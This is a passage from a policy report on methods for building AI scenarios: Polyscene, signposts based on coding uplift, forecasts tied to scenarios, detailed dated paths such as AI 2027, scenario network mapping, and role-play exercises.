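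They tested the program on wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, using data from before 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. With a limit of five events, a laptop took about eight seconds to find eight endings. Five pairs went to war in at least one story. Three of these five had fought by January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

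Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three of these wars only about 2% of the time. But a well-informed person might have picked the same pairs, because the 2021 data already showed Iran as hostile to Israel and the United States, and Russia as tense with Ukraine. The researchers also chose the six countries after the wars had happened. They did not ask a workshop the same question, so the test can't show whether Polyscene does better than a group of experts.

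The second test, on shipping routes, had mixed results. The set of stories for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but in the story the ships divert because something blocks the canal, whereas the real ships were avoiding attacks in the Red Sea. The set did not include the factories that stopped work the following month for lack of parts, because that outcome needed more than five events. On the Panama route, one shipping line moved cargo by rail during a drought, which no story could include because the model had no railway.

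Polyscene helps with several objections to using scenarios for AI. An analyst can rerun it in seconds with new data. It handles linked drivers better than a grid does, because an ending appears only if some chain of events leads there. It also allows events that no actor brings about, such as a drought, and requires only that they have consequences. An analyst could add an unexplained breakthrough in AI, which a workshop would probably reject.

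However, the stories depend entirely on the person who writes the model. For wars, the researchers built 65 kinds of action from an existing catalogue of event types. They had no such catalogue for shipping, so they assembled 17 kinds of action from five published sources. A team working on AI would probably face the harder task of working without a catalogue, and would have to rewrite its rules as AI gained new abilities. The program would repeat any mistake about those abilities in every story.

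### Signposts with dates and thresholds

Revising a set of scenarios between workshops takes less work than replacing it, provided someone notices when a revision is due. Groups tend to leave signposts until the end, when everyone is tired. Serious Insights' *The case for Agile Scenario Planning*, by a consultant who sells the service, says few organisations commit to an early-warning system and even fewer pay to maintain one. It recommends working in short bursts on one task at a time, and reviewing the scenarios when events clearly favour one direction, when a new uncertainty could replace an axis, or when an old uncertainty is settled.

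According to Phadnis, the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with everything except weapons, had 15 experts review about 100 signals each quarter. They picked the 20 or 30 most relevant and debated those with managers. The agency spotted a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags and adjusted its logistics strategy sooner as a result. If each review took every expert a day, that would add up to 60 expert-days a year.

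A useful signpost for AI needs a measure, a threshold, a date and an official who has agreed in advance what to do. One possible measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI.

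On these figures, the time to reach an uplift of U is 5 × log₂(U − 1) months. An uplift of 5 would take 10 months, until about the late spring of 2027, and an uplift of 20 would take 21 months. The UK government could therefore set up a signpost like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Coding uplift at any leading AI company, from an independent trial |
| Threshold | 5 |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
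| Who measures it | The AI Security Institute, every quarter |
| What it would suggest | Take-Off is more likely, and the slow path less likely |
| Who acts | A named official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Action within 30 days | The Government Office for Science updates its capability scale, and departments test their emergency plans against Take-Off |

The AI companies would first have to give the institute access to their engineers. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on indirect evidence, and estimates of coding uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. If a signpost didn't specify which source to use, officials couldn't tell how close it was to its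 threshold.

A threshold of 5 would give about 11 months' warning before uplift reached 20. A threshold of 3 would give about 16 months, but 3 is hard to tell from 2 with evidence this poor, so officials would get more false alarms. Neither leaves enough time for a new law, so the response has to rely on staff and powers the government already has.

Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes bad news harder to ignore. Phadnis warns that leaders sometimes half-consciously suppress signals they don't want to hear. With a written rule, an official who did nothing would at least have to explain why.

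Signposts work well for steady change, and a few specialists can maintain them. They are less useful for jumps, because AI could go far beyond the threshold between two quarterly reviews. A team may also be watching the wrong thing. Phadnis therefore values signals that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest the scenarios need revision. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 were such a signal for the UK's slow path.

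### Forecasts, detailed paths and role-play

Other methods make up for different weaknesses of a workshop:

| Method | Speed | Expertise | Linked drivers | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts attached to scenarios | Updates take days | Needs good forecasters, who have often underestimated AI | Conditional questions can measure the links | Puts a probability on a jump, often too low |
| One detailed, dated path | Slow to write but easy to check | Needs specialists | All drivers change together over time | Shows one jump closely and leaves out the rest |
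| Participants write their own paths | About a day | Needs people who follow AI closely | Each writer has to reconcile their own views | Produces varied jumps with little checking |
| Scenario networks | Several days for the workshop alone | Needs a mix of specialists | Arrows show what leads to what | Only those that participants think of |
| Role-play | Quick to play, slower to design | The facilitator can supply it | Links emerge from the players' decisions | The facilitator can introduce one without warning |

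Scenario planners and forecasters have traditionally disagreed about whether anyone can put odds on the future. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued for combining the two approaches in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article presented by the think tank New America. Planners would imagine a range of futures, and forecasters would regularly update their judgment of which one seemed to be emerging. But forecasters can't simply assign a probability to a whole scenario. *Future Indices*, from the security and technology think tank CSET, quotes Tetlock, Scoblic and Barbara Mellers as saying that questions precise enough to settle can't be "big" ones.

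RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have worked out a way to combine scenarios with forecasting, which Molly Hickman and colleagues summarise in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, breaks them down into drivers and signals, and turns the signals into questions with clear answers. It keeps the questions whose answers would be most informative. The team then uses forecasts on those questions to update the scenarios, and reconsiders its assumptions when an answer surprises it.

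The coding signpost shows how a forecast on a small question can change the odds of a big scenario. Suppose officials give Take-Off a 10% chance, and think coding uplift has an 80% chance of reaching 5 by the deadline if the world is heading for Take-Off and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of reaching 5 is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. If uplift does reach 5, the probability of Take-Off rises to 31% (0.08 ÷ 0.26), and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 3%. Suppose forecasters then raise the chance of reaching 5 from 26% to 50%. The probability of Take-Off rises from 10% to about 17%, before anyone knows the answer. If a "yes" were equally likely in every scenario, the forecast wouldn't change the odds of any of them.

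This would help officials decide on expensive preparations, but the calculations would be only as reliable as the forecasts, and officials would have to pay attention to the results. According to fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a study of two forecasting efforts, including a US intelligence tournament, found that policymakers essentially ignored the results. Officials might pay more attention to forecasts attached to scenarios their departments already use.

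A more radical alternative is to describe one future in detail, with dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is unlikely. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

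The dates also make the story easy to check. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project compared it with events and found that progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in the story. The section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading AI companies were less secure than expected. The team uses the measured pace to adjust its dates. At 75% of the story's pace, a company would come to prefer AI to human engineers in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

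Dates are also the least stable part of such a story. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said at the time that the team's forecasts had already been later than 2027 when it published. In 2026, the team moved its dates earlier again. The team also grades its own work, and the result depends on which measures it includes.

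The Government Office for Science could commission a dated sequence of events for the Take-Off scenario alone, to show the acceleration that the scenario leaves out. This would be a poor replacement for the full set of scenarios, because a plan that works in one detailed future may fail in all the others.

Participants can also write such paths themselves. Lifland helped run a workshop in which people wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then reviewed each other's work in groups of three. They asked each other when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen the scenario come true up to a given stage. Each stage then serves as a personal signpost, because people have said in advance how reaching it would change their minds. Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of their time, but this doesn't show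 that their forecasts improved. Lifland thought the main benefit was that it made people do something they had already wanted to do.

Letting people write separate paths also avoids the need for consensus, which AI experts have found hard to reach. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop where 13 specialists tried to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI. The specialists tended to favour routes that matched their own research, and they produced only a set of milestones. A decade later, advances in AI had arguably called more than half of that map into question.

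Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose scenario network mapping instead. About 20 people spend several days building 30 to 50 small scenarios and connecting them with arrows to show which could lead to which. The method suits AI's linked uncertainties, since one advance can open up several paths. But it is hard to use for stress-testing, because few departments would test a policy against 50 scenarios.

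Role-play examines how people would respond as events unfold. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI development, teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to do in each round, and facilitators work out the consequences. The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises for people from academia, technology and public policy, according to the EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, an online reference page. Role-play doesn't require participants to settle the links between drivers beforehand. If one team gets ahead, the others may race, cooperate or try to sabotage it, so players can see how rising capability affects international relations.

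The facilitator's judgement matters as much in a game as the analyst's model does in Polyscene. A facilitator who expects slow AI progress will run a game in which AI progresses slowly. Each session also follows only one path, and players may take risks that real ministers would avoid. A department could reduce these problems by playing the same situation several times with different facilitators.

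The exercise could start from Transformation Economy, for instance, and have AI make a year's progress overnight in the second round. The people playing the regulator would have to decide which cases to drop, whom to call and what they could do without a new law. If they ran out of qualified staff by the third round, the department would have found a weakness it could fix before any such jump occurred.
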